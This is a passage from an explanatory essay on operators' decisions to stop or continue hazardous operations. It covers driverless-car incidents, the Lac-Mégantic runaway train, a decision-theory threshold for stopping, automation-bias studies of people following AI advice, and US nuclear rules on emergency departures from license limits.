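These figures are old and omit the accidents that crews prevented by stopping. Even so, high-speed stops are a tiny share of rejected take-offs but account for most of the overruns, so a pilot trained to think of stopping as the cautious choice would be wrong at 140 knots.

When regulators ground a fleet, they have to allow for the aircraft already in the air. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect on March 13, 2019, after two crashes, but Perez notes that the order let aircraft in flight complete their "soonest planned landing".

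### Driverless cars

A car can stop within seconds on almost any street, but whether stopping reduces the risk of a crash depends a great deal on where the car is and what is around it. Driverless-car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces this risk when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report to the federal road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The company recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. On October 24, California's motor vehicle department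 suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, the car was already in the safest state available when it stopped, but it moved again because it did not detect the person underneath.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the employees fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and directed the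 cars to pull over and park.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, but when many cars wait at once, they can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A single instruction to "stop when unsure" would not have solved both Waymo's problem and Cruise's, because Waymo had to make its cars stop less, while Cruise had to make its cars stay still in more situations.

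### A parked train at Lac-Mégantic

Late on July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He left one locomotive running and went to a hotel. Soon afterwards that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, which cut off the fuel and put out the fire. They then left. About an hour after the shutdown, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

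The locomotive's engine had been powering a compressor that supplied the air brakes. The rest of the holding force came from hand brakes, which work mechanically and don't need air. The engineer had set seven of them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay on the slope. The figures in the TSB's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* show how it lost that force:

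| Braking force, in pounds | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the locomotive running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| About an hour after the shutdown | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |

The railway's rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train. The engineer tested them but left the locomotives' air brakes on, so he could not tell that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train by themselves. The company required at least nine hand brakes, but the TSB's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed at least 17 and perhaps as many as 26.

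Automatic protections did not help either. The train's other air brakes would have applied automatically if the pressure had fallen by about 3 pounds per square inch per minute, but it fell only about a third as fast. Another device might have applied the brakes when the firefighters switched off the breakers in the cab, but the railway had not wired it to do so. Two of the other locomotives could restart automatically when air pressure fell. The engineer had shut them down, unaware of an instruction to leave them running.

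The firefighters had good reason to shut down the burning locomotive, and they followed the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman to meet them, but he had no background in operating locomotives. A traffic controller more than 100 miles away knew that no locomotive was running and assumed the hand brakes would hold. The company did not call the engineer back to start another locomotive, partly because his required rest would then have delayed the next morning's departure. Each person could reasonably think the emergency was over, and nobody at the scene was responsible for checking whether the train was still secure.

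The railway industry had seen this danger before. In December 2011, an engineer elsewhere in Quebec used the emergency brakes to stop an iron-ore train on a steep slope and then set its hand brakes. An hour later the train rolled away, according to the TSB's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013), published less than six months before Lac-Mégantic. After the Lac-Mégantic derailment, some of the locomotives stopped on another slope for about 90 minutes and then rolled back toward the town.

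Canada's transport department responded by prohibiting railways from leaving locomotives coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track. It also ordered them to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from unauthorized entry.

A stop needs a defined end state and a person responsible for reaching and keeping it. For a chemical reactor, the end state might be a cool, depressurized vessel, with the qualified operator responsible. For an Underground train stopped at a platform, it should include getting the passengers off when there is smoke, but London Underground had not made clear enough who could start an evacuation. At Nantes, it should have been a train that the hand brakes alone could hold, and someone trained to test those brakes needed to do so after the locomotive was shut down and before everyone left.

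## How sure should an operator be, and how well do people judge?

Stopping can do harm, so an operator has to weigh the risk of stopping needlessly against the risk of failing to stop when necessary. Decision theory gives a formula for how likely a hazard must be to justify stopping. It assumes that the operator wants the lowest average loss and can either stop now or carry on.

### The stopping threshold

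Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A stop may come too late to prevent all of that loss, so let r be the share that still occurs. Let c be the loss caused by stopping, including any danger that the stop itself creates.

An operator who carries on loses pL on average. An operator who stops pays c for certain and still loses rL if the hazard is real, which makes an average of c + prL. Stopping is the better choice when c + prL is less than pL, which rearranges to:

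p > c / ((1 − r)L)

The threshold on the right-hand side is the cost of stopping divided by the amount a stop would save if the hazard were real.

Stopping an escalator usually causes only a short delay and may save a life, so the threshold is very low. If an airliner bursts a tire after V1, the decision speed, stopping risks running it off the runway and prevents very little harm. The harm from stopping is then greater than the harm it could prevent, which puts the threshold above 100 percent, so even a pilot who is certain about the tire should continue the takeoff.

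### A worked case

Suppose shutting down a chemical unit costs $2 million, a major release would cost $500 million, and shutting down would prevent 80 percent of that loss. The threshold for shutting down is then a release probability of 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5 percent.

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 in 10,000 situations of a certain kind, and the operator notices a warning sign that appears in 90 percent of hazardous situations and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million such situations, 100 are hazardous, and 90 of those show the sign. Of the 999,900 harmless situations, 9,999 also show it. The sign therefore appears in 10,089 situations, of which 90, or about 0.9 percent, are hazardous. An operator who concludes from the sign that the hazard is 90 percent likely is ignoring how rare the hazard is.

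That is still above the threshold, so the operator should stop, even though on average only one such stop in 112 will catch a real hazard. The 112 stops together cost $224 million, and the one that catches the hazard saves $400 million. A manager who reviews the stops one at a time will see a long run of apparent mistakes, especially since reviewers tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

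### Why carrying on takes more certainty

On the same figures, an operator who keeps the unit running after the warning sign should be more than 99.5 percent sure that there is no hazard. The operator could be 99.99 percent sure before the sign appeared, but only 99.1 percent sure afterwards. Most people would feel safe at that level, even though it is too low to justify keeping the unit running.

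This is a strong argument for letting many people stop a system and few people keep it running. A deckhand who sees a frayed sling may have enough evidence to call a stop. Showing that a warning is false usually takes instruments, training and time, so a reactor crew that can shut the reactor down because of a doubt needs independent verification to restart it.

But wide authority to call a stop works best when each person can see something the others can't. Suppose ten people watch the same gauge, each independently sees a false warning sign 1 percent of the time, and the plant stops whenever anyone objects. In a harmless situation, the chance that at least one of them will call a stop is nearly 10 percent. Only about 0.1 percent of the stops will catch a real hazard, which is below the threshold. People who are all looking at the same thing should compare what they see before calling a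 stop, if they have time.

### Waiting for a second check

More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. In the invented case, suppose the operator can check for a second sign that is as reliable as the first and independent of it. The probability of a hazard rises to about 45 percent if the sign appears and falls to about 0.09 percent if it doesn't, in which case the unit can keep running. The check may therefore avoid a $2 million shutdown.

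However, a later stop usually prevents less of the loss. With these numbers, the check is worth making only if a stop afterwards would still prevent at least 40 percent of the loss. Otherwise the operator should stop the system before investigating.

A check also adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first reading. Two gauges on one blocked pipe will show the same wrong reading. A reassuring result doesn't explain a worrying one, but the Deepwater Horizon crew treated it as if it did when they accepted their second pressure test.

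### Where the formula fails

The biggest weakness is that operators rarely know the probabilities. If the hazard in the invented case were present in 1 in 20,000 situations instead of 1 in 10,000, p would fall to about 0.45 percent and the unit should keep running. Nobody could tell those two rates apart for an accident that has never happened at the plant. With a plain rule, such as the IAEA's advice to make a reactor safe when its staff do not understand it, the crew at least does not have to guess.

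The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. If the company would pay only a tenth of the $500 million and its neighbors would suffer the rest, the company's own threshold would be 5 percent, ten times the threshold that counts everyone's losses. The operator's personal threshold may be even higher, because a needless stop could bring a reprimand while the savings from a good one go to other people. Bans on reprisal are meant to correct this.

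Finally, the formula treats every stop as a separate event. But people respond more slowly to an alarm that has been wrong fifty times, so needless stops delay later responses as well as losing production. The best remedy is usually a more accurate alarm. If the false-sign rate in the example fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the probability that a warning is real would almost double.

### Pilots who land from unstable approaches

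Airlines have tried to replace guesswork with fixed criteria in one common stopping decision, whether to abandon a landing approach. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it reaches a fixed height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Airline policy then calls for a go-around, in which the crew add power, climb away and try again.

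Crews seldom go around from an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 percent of all approaches and found that only about 3 percent of the unstable ones end in a go-around. In 10,000 approaches, that means up to 400 unstable ones and about a dozen go-arounds.

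The report estimates that deciding to go around could prevent 54 percent of all airline accidents. About 65 percent of accidents happen during approach and landing, and according to an earlier Foundation study, a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of the cases in which an aircraft left the runway. Multiplying those figures gives 54 percent. I would treat this as an upper limit, because it assumes that crews would recognize the danger in time and that the extra go-arounds would cause no accidents. In just over half of the runway cases, the approach was stable and the trouble began during the landing.

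Going around carries risks too. Pilots reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit. Blajev and Curtis conclude that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier, which is the same comparison as in the formula.

Airlines set the conditions for abandoning an approach in advance, partly so that a tired pilot close to the ground doesn't have to estimate a probability. A pilot who continues an unstable approach despite those conditions is replacing a considered policy with a quick guess. The guess may sometimes be right, since most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, but each smooth landing also makes the guess look better than it was.

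To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots with a median of 10,000 flying hours. Pilots who had recently both landed and gone around from an unstable approach were randomly assigned to describe one or the other. The researchers concluded that pilots underestimated the risk, communicated poorly in the cockpit and thought the official criteria unrealistic. These reasons are plausible, but they come from pilots' memories of events up to five years old, and people often rationalize their decisions.

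The pilots may have a point about the criteria. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that some of the Foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They also surveyed 128 managers and found them generally disengaged from the problem. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the managers' survey finished it, which the researchers took as further evidence of disengagement. The low completion rate also means the managers who answered may not be typical.

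### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. The trouble was obvious and the threshold for stopping the escalator was close to zero, yet nobody nearby stopped it.

According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, many on the staircase alongside. Two tugged at him briefly and walked on. Nobody called for help until he had been trapped for about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the transit authority took more than 22 minutes to reach the man, who died ten days later.

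Research cited by Perez gives reason to doubt that the riders were indifferent. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security footage of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine of ten. The two riders who pulled at the man did try to help, but they may not have noticed the button, or may have thought that only staff could use it. Legal authority to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't know that they have it. Other riders may have mistaken the man for someone sleeping or drunk.

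On July 31, another rider's clothing got caught in an escalator at the same station. This time the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reported that the transit authority praised the person who hit the stop and told the public that anyone may press the button.

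Between the two incidents, news outlets showed the February video, and the neighboring City of Cambridge published *Escalator Safety* (2026), which tells riders to look for the stop buttons at the top and bottom of an escalator as they approach it. The publicity may have helped, but two incidents are too few to show that. The rescuer in July was also on the same escalator and close to a button.

### Misread alarms at La Porte

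Workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, had many warnings on the night of November 15, 2014, but had an innocent explanation for each. The plant used methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. About 24,000 pounds of it escaped and killed four workers, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

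Days earlier, during a shutdown, water had entered a methyl mercaptan pipe and formed an ice-like plug. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. The chemical expands when it warms, so they also opened valves to a waste-gas line to relieve the pressure. When the plug melted, liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into that line, which ran through a closed building.

High-pressure alarms began at 2:51 am. Operators blamed condensate, mostly water, which often collected in the waste-gas line and was regularly drained by hand. Draining it "just became a normal response," an investigator said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*. Sometime between 3:01 and 3:13, a worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the liquid turned to vapor and killed him.

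Three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms between 3:24 and 3:26, but the operator at the control board was still trying to lower the pressure. At about 3:30 another operator radioed for help. She and two of the colleagues who went in after her also died. The building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn them of the gas.

In the previous 17 hours, leaks from the troubleshooting had set off 32 gas alarms, or about one every half hour. Workers had come to see the alarms and the smell as part of the job. But the detectors were set to 25 parts per million, well above the federal exposure ceiling of 10, so each alarm indicated a real leak at an unsafe level. Workers had apparently concluded that the alarms were harmless because nobody had been hurt yet.

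High pressure in that line nearly always meant water, so the condensate theory was reasonable on an ordinary night. But workers had just connected the line to a pipe full of methyl mercaptan and were heating it, so the usual odds no longer applied.

The workers also had options besides stopping or carrying on. They could have worn breathing apparatus to drain the line, which would have taken a few more minutes and might have saved the supervisor even though their theory was wrong. When a precaution takes so little time, even slight doubt justifies it.

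### Automation bias in the cockpit

People at La Porte discounted their instruments, but people can also trust a machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, or act on its bad advice.

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator with faults planted in its automation. The pilots missed about half of the faults that the automation didn't announce. When the display falsely reported an engine fire, the other indications stayed normal, but every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown.

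In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simpler flying task with reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. They caught 59 percent of the events the aid failed to report, while students with only the gauges caught 97 percent of those events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students using it followed the instruction.

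These experiments used much simpler automation than today's AI, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Still, the students with the aid had all the information the others had, and did worse because they stopped looking at it.

### Do people override AI at the right times?

Researchers need to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

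In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 percent of the right advice and accepted about 61 percent of the wrong advice. Only about a third of their overrides corrected an error. They scored below 67 percent in every version of the experiment, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

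*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar pattern in an experiment on collision-avoidance maneuvers. Participants followed 75.3 percent of the right recommendations but also 56.6 percent of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only to some extent.

Some of those people might have made the same mistake without any advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see the AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 29 of 51 simulated consultations, or 56.9 percent. Physicians who couldn't see it made the same error in 19 of 47, or 40.4 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison suggests that counting how often people agree with an AI's wrong advice can greatly overstate its influence.

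*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
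|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters had built up participants' trust and then introduced frequent errors, so the effect could be smaller in a real product with a different error rate.

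*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice, and could then change their answer. After adjusting for differences such as AI background, the researchers estimated the chance of following wrong AI advice at 8.3 percent for a cadet and 18.2 percent for a member of the public.

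Training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include trials in which people kept a first answer that was already correct.

Teams answering quiz questions in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) erred even less often. The AI misled them in 1.7 percent of cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from its help. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10 percent.

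The range may be wide partly because people try harder at work they know and care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks in their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The mammogram results show, however, that expertise does not always prevent automation bias.

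People can also trust a recommendation less and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Accepting may have been easier than working out the right answer. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra effort.

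The evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less. These findings don't justify assuming that an operator in an emergency will rely on automation either more or less than usual.

In most of these tasks, the stakes were low or the two kinds of error were equally bad. Calling a fair price too high is about as bad as the reverse, but in a chemical plant a missed stop can be hundreds of times worse than a needless one. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people can spot a machine's errors than of whether they would stop a dangerous process.

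In the used-car experiment, people were only about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. In the invented chemical plant, a warning sign has to be about 50 times as common in real hazards as in harmless situations to justify a stop. A vague distrust of the computer would be far too weak to justify one if it were no more accurate than the car buyers' doubts. A trained crew's confusion about a plant they know well is probably much stronger evidence, because it should be rare when the plant is running normally.

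### What might improve people's judgment

Explaining the AI's reasoning is a popular remedy, and it raised accuracy slightly in the used-car experiment. People accepted 74.6 percent of correct advice with an explanation and 69.9 percent without one. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, rejecting 37.7 percent of it with an explanation and 40.0 percent without one.

Mishra and colleagues also tried showing separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People then accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and rejected 35.8 percent of the wrong advice instead of 41.9 percent. Agreement between the two assessments reassured them, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. An operator could make the same mistake with two alarms that depend on one sensor.

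A blunt warning worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some heard that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, others heard the same fact phrased as the AI being right 80 percent of the time, and a third group heard nothing. On images where the AI gave wrong advice, their error rates were 13, 20 and 29 percent respectively. The warning had no visible effect on accuracy when the AI was right, so this simple remedy is worth trying elsewhere.

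Accountability can help too. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. In a workplace, however, people who expect to have to justify every stop may decide not to make one.

Another option is for the operator and the system to judge independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgments was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Nuclear plants already do something similar for stops, since either the automatic trips or the operator's manual scram can shut down the reactor on its own. This makes missed stops less likely but needless ones more likely.

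For unstable approaches, Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic cockpit alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure. They also want airlines to set targets for go-arounds and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. A no-blame policy should make pilots more willing to explain why they continued, and it removes one personal reason to avoid going around. The evidence for it comes from surveys and accident reviews, not from a trial. Airlines could run a trial fairly easily, because many already use flight recorder data to count unstable approaches. They could compare go-around rates before and after introducing the policy.

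## When may an operator go outside the approved limits or switch off a protection?

A crew that abandons a landing or presses a stop button stays within the approved limits. In an emergency departure, an operator decides on the spot to go outside those limits because people are in danger and no step within the limits will protect them. A bypass switches off a protection for testing or repair while the plant is running. Staff usually plan this and have time to put something else in the protection's place. The rules for emergency departures and bypasses are very different.

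### Why US reactor crews got an emergency exception

Until 1983, US nuclear rules made no exception for emergencies. When the NRC (1982) proposed one, it told a congressional subcommittee that its regulations did not permit departures from a license or its technical specifications under any conditions. It wrote that companies were understandably reluctant to break their licenses and that absolute compliance could prevent them from protecting the public.

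The NRC took an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had accumulators, tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor automatically when its pressure falls. Once the water has gone in, nitrogen can follow it into the core and obstruct the flow of coolant. To prevent this, a crew might have to close off the accumulators while the reactor was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen that need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited the step. Because the accumulators are themselves a protection, going outside the approved limits in an emergency can include switching off a protection.

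The NRC also described more ordinary problems. Emergency procedures may conflict if several things fail at once, and an accident may unfold differently than a procedure's writers imagined. A routine equipment test that falls due during an emergency can distract the crew or take equipment out of use when they need it.

### What 50.54(x) requires

The exception is now paragraph (x) of a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54. The current text in the eCFR allows a licensee, the company that holds the plant's license, to "take reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification" in an emergency. The exception covers only license conditions and technical specifications, so other regulations still apply. The technical specifications include the safety limits, such as the maximum pressure in the vessel, so a crew may cross even a safety limit if the conditions are met.

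The paragraph does not define an emergency. The NRC's 1982 examples suggest that the term covers both accidents the analysts had studied and ones they had missed, provided that following the license would interfere with protecting people.

The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", so saving equipment or avoiding lost production is not enough. The need must also be immediate, and the NRC wrote in 1982 that it did not intend the rule to apply where there was time for a license amendment.

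Finally, there must be no compliant action "immediately apparent" that can provide "adequate or equivalent protection". Read literally, this means a crew with an adequate compliant option has to use it, even if breaking the license would work slightly better. But the test depends on what the crew can see at the time, so a compliant solution that an engineer finds a week later doesn't make the departure unlawful.

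These conditions leave a lot to judgment. The Commission admitted in 1982 that its proposal gave companies little guidance on when they could depart from a license, and gave its staff no standard for deciding when to penalize them. It asked for comments on both points. The rule still doesn't list qualifying situations, which is probably right, because it is meant for situations that nobody has listed.

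However, a crew can't be certain beforehand that the NRC will agree with its decision. The agency tried to reassure crews by writing that it would take enforcement action only if a departure was unreasonable in all the relevant circumstances, so a crew that makes a reasonable mistake should escape punishment. When the Commission approved the proposal in July 1982, Commissioner Roberts added that the NRC should consider those circumstances carefully (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The agency also expected companies to use the rule rarely.

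### Who must approve a departure

Paragraph (y) requires approval, "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator", before the action. Senior operators hold a higher license than the operators at the controls and direct their work. The same rule also requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever the reactor is operating, so approval may take only a few seconds.

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued for this requirement in 1982 because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on both the basis and the importance of the technical specifications. That is a good reason, since someone who doesn't know why a limit exists can't judge the risk of crossing it.

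An NRC group that reviewed the Three Mile Island accident wanted the most senior company and NRC staff available to agree to any departure. The Commission decided not to require the NRC's agreement because it thought such a requirement would amount to amending the license without the proper procedure, and would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. NRC staff at the site also might not be qualified to judge the proposal. The regulator can also review a decision more impartially if it did not help to make it.

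In a serious emergency, a plant's emergency director takes overall charge and may not hold an operator's license. In a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC said that people senior to the control room staff could approve a departure even if they had no operator's license, and did not need a senior operator to agree. On this reading, "as a minimum" sets the lowest rank that may approve a departure. The NRC pointed out that it had already said in 1983, when explaining the final rule, that the decision would pass to more senior staff if they were available.

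The question arose because an industry template for security plans, which the NRC approved in 2004, called for the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. Some people in the industry thought this contradicted the agency's earlier position. The NRC replied that the template was one acceptable approach and that companies could choose whether to follow it. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists a clarification under the same title, issued on October 29, 2008.

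The NRC's reading keeps a single chain of command, which is valuable in an emergency. But it undermines Gilinsky's reason for the requirement, because an emergency director without a license may know less about the limit than the operator who wants to cross it. Plants would do better to follow the template where they can. Asking a senior operator who is already in the control room takes very little time, and that person may know of a compliant alternative.

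### A technician trapped in containment

A 2011 draft of the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* gives an example of a departure. A reactor was running at full power with a technician inside its containment structure. People entered and left the structure through an upper and a lower airlock, each with two doors in series so that one could always stay shut. Workers had replaced a seal on the upper airlock's outer door but had not finished retesting it, so the door did not count as working.

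Then the lower airlock failed. The technician could leave only through the upper one, but opening its inner door would mean the containment no longer counted as sealed. The upper airlock was not due back in service for another 20 hours, and nobody knew how long the lower one would take to repair. The company used 50.54(x) to open the inner door.

The action meets the requirement to protect the public only because the NRC interprets "public health and safety" to include plant personnel. The only person in difficulty was a worker, so without that interpretation the crew would have reduced the protection of everyone outside the plant to help someone the rule did not cover.

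Whether immediate action was needed is harder to judge. The company considered it necessary for the technician's safety, but the NRC's account gives no radiation level or temperature and mentions no injury. Twenty hours in a hot area, or one with a high radiation dose, would clearly be an emergency, but in a cool area with little radiation it would be unpleasant and perhaps not an emergency. A trapped person also can't get medical help quickly, and the 20 hours was only an estimate.

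The operators could have stayed within the rules by waiting for one of the airlocks or shutting the reactor down. A shutdown would have reduced the radiation around the technician, but it would not have got the technician out quickly, because the plant would normally also have had to cool down before they could open the containment, which can take a day or more. The account doesn't discuss a shutdown, though it would have been worth considering if radiation was the main danger.

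Opening the door also has to be reasonable given the risk to everyone else. Suppose an accident that needs a sealed containment happens once in 1,000 years of operation, and the door is open for five minutes. The chance of such an accident in those five minutes is about 1 in 100 million. The crew could reduce the risk further by postponing any work that might disturb the reactor. When the risk to others is this small, even a modest danger to the technician justifies opening the door.

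A senior operator or someone more senior had to approve the step first. The account attributes the decision only to "the licensee", so it doesn't show who approved it. The control room told the NRC afterwards that it had used the exception. On balance the case fits the rule, though the weakest point is whether the step was needed immediately.

### When the regulator agrees not to enforce a limit

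Suppose a reactor's backup pump breaks. The technical specifications allow 72 hours to repair it before the plant must shut down, but the repair will take 80. Nobody is in immediate danger, so 50.54(x) doesn't apply. The company can ask for an emergency license amendment. If there isn't time for that, it can ask for enforcement discretion, in which the regulator agrees not to enforce a requirement for a limited period.

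The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), part of its enforcement manual, explains why the agency might agree not to enforce a limit. The agency regards steady operation at power and cold shutdown as the two safest conditions for a reactor, and moving between them can add risk. Forcing a shutdown eight hours before a repair is finished could therefore add more risk than it prevents.

The company has to show that it understands the cause of the problem, could not reasonably have avoided it, and will take steps to compensate for the extra risk. In the pump example, it might postpone work on the other backup pumps. It also has to estimate the extra chance of damage to the core:

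extra chance = (yearly core damage rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × duration in years

If the fault raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000, five extra days add a chance of about 4 in 10 million. The NRC's guideline is 5 in 10 million, which this plant would reach after about six days. A second guideline, for a large early release of radioactive material, is ten times stricter. The NRC staff don't treat either guideline as a strict pass-or-fail limit, because the estimates are uncertain and the staff also consider risks the calculation can't include.

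An NRC regional administrator decides whether to grant discretion, with the agreement of headquarters. The company must keep following the license while it waits for an answer. Requests for more than five days should be rare, but earlier guidance from the NRC (1999) let regional offices grant up to 14 days. The agency will not grant discretion for planned maintenance, for convenience or to let a plant exceed a safety limit.

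A shutdown during severe weather might leave people without electricity when they need it most. Under the 1999 guidance, the NRC could weigh that danger against the radiological risk of continuing to operate. But an outside official had to declare the emergency, and the company had to give the official's name and telephone number. This was a sensible safeguard against a company exaggerating the public's need for its electricity.

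Even when the NRC grants discretion, the plant is still violating its license, and the agency may penalize the company for whatever caused the problem. Under 50.54(x), a departure that meets the conditions is lawful, and the crew can act without asking the NRC. The difference is reasonable because the company with the broken pump has time to ask and a financial reason to keep running, so someone outside the company should decide.

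### Newer reactors

Developers of new reactors can now choose a different set of licensing rules, Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53's emergency exception, § 53.740(h) in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keeps the conditions of 50.54(x) almost word for word, including the need for approval before the action.

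Part 53 mainly changes who may approve a departure. At plants that depend on human action to limit an accident, a senior operator must still approve it. At plants that don't, which Part 53 calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, a generally licensed reactor operator may approve it. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the general license reduces the need for site-specific licensing.

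This fits the design, because a reactor that cools itself without human help should rarely need an emergency departure from the approved limits. But a crew would need one only after something unexpected had happened, perhaps including a failure of the features meant to make human action unnecessary. The person approving it would then need to understand the limits at least as well as a senior operator at an older plant. Whether the new operators understand them that well will depend on their training, and few if any have yet faced such a decision.

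Both sets of rules also have a separate exception for national security emergencies (eCFR, Part 53). In the older version, Congress or the president must first establish the emergency, and the action must serve objectives that the national command authority has set through the Commission. The action doesn't have to protect people near the plant, and it doesn't need the senior operator's approval required by paragraph (y).

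### Pilots and ship masters

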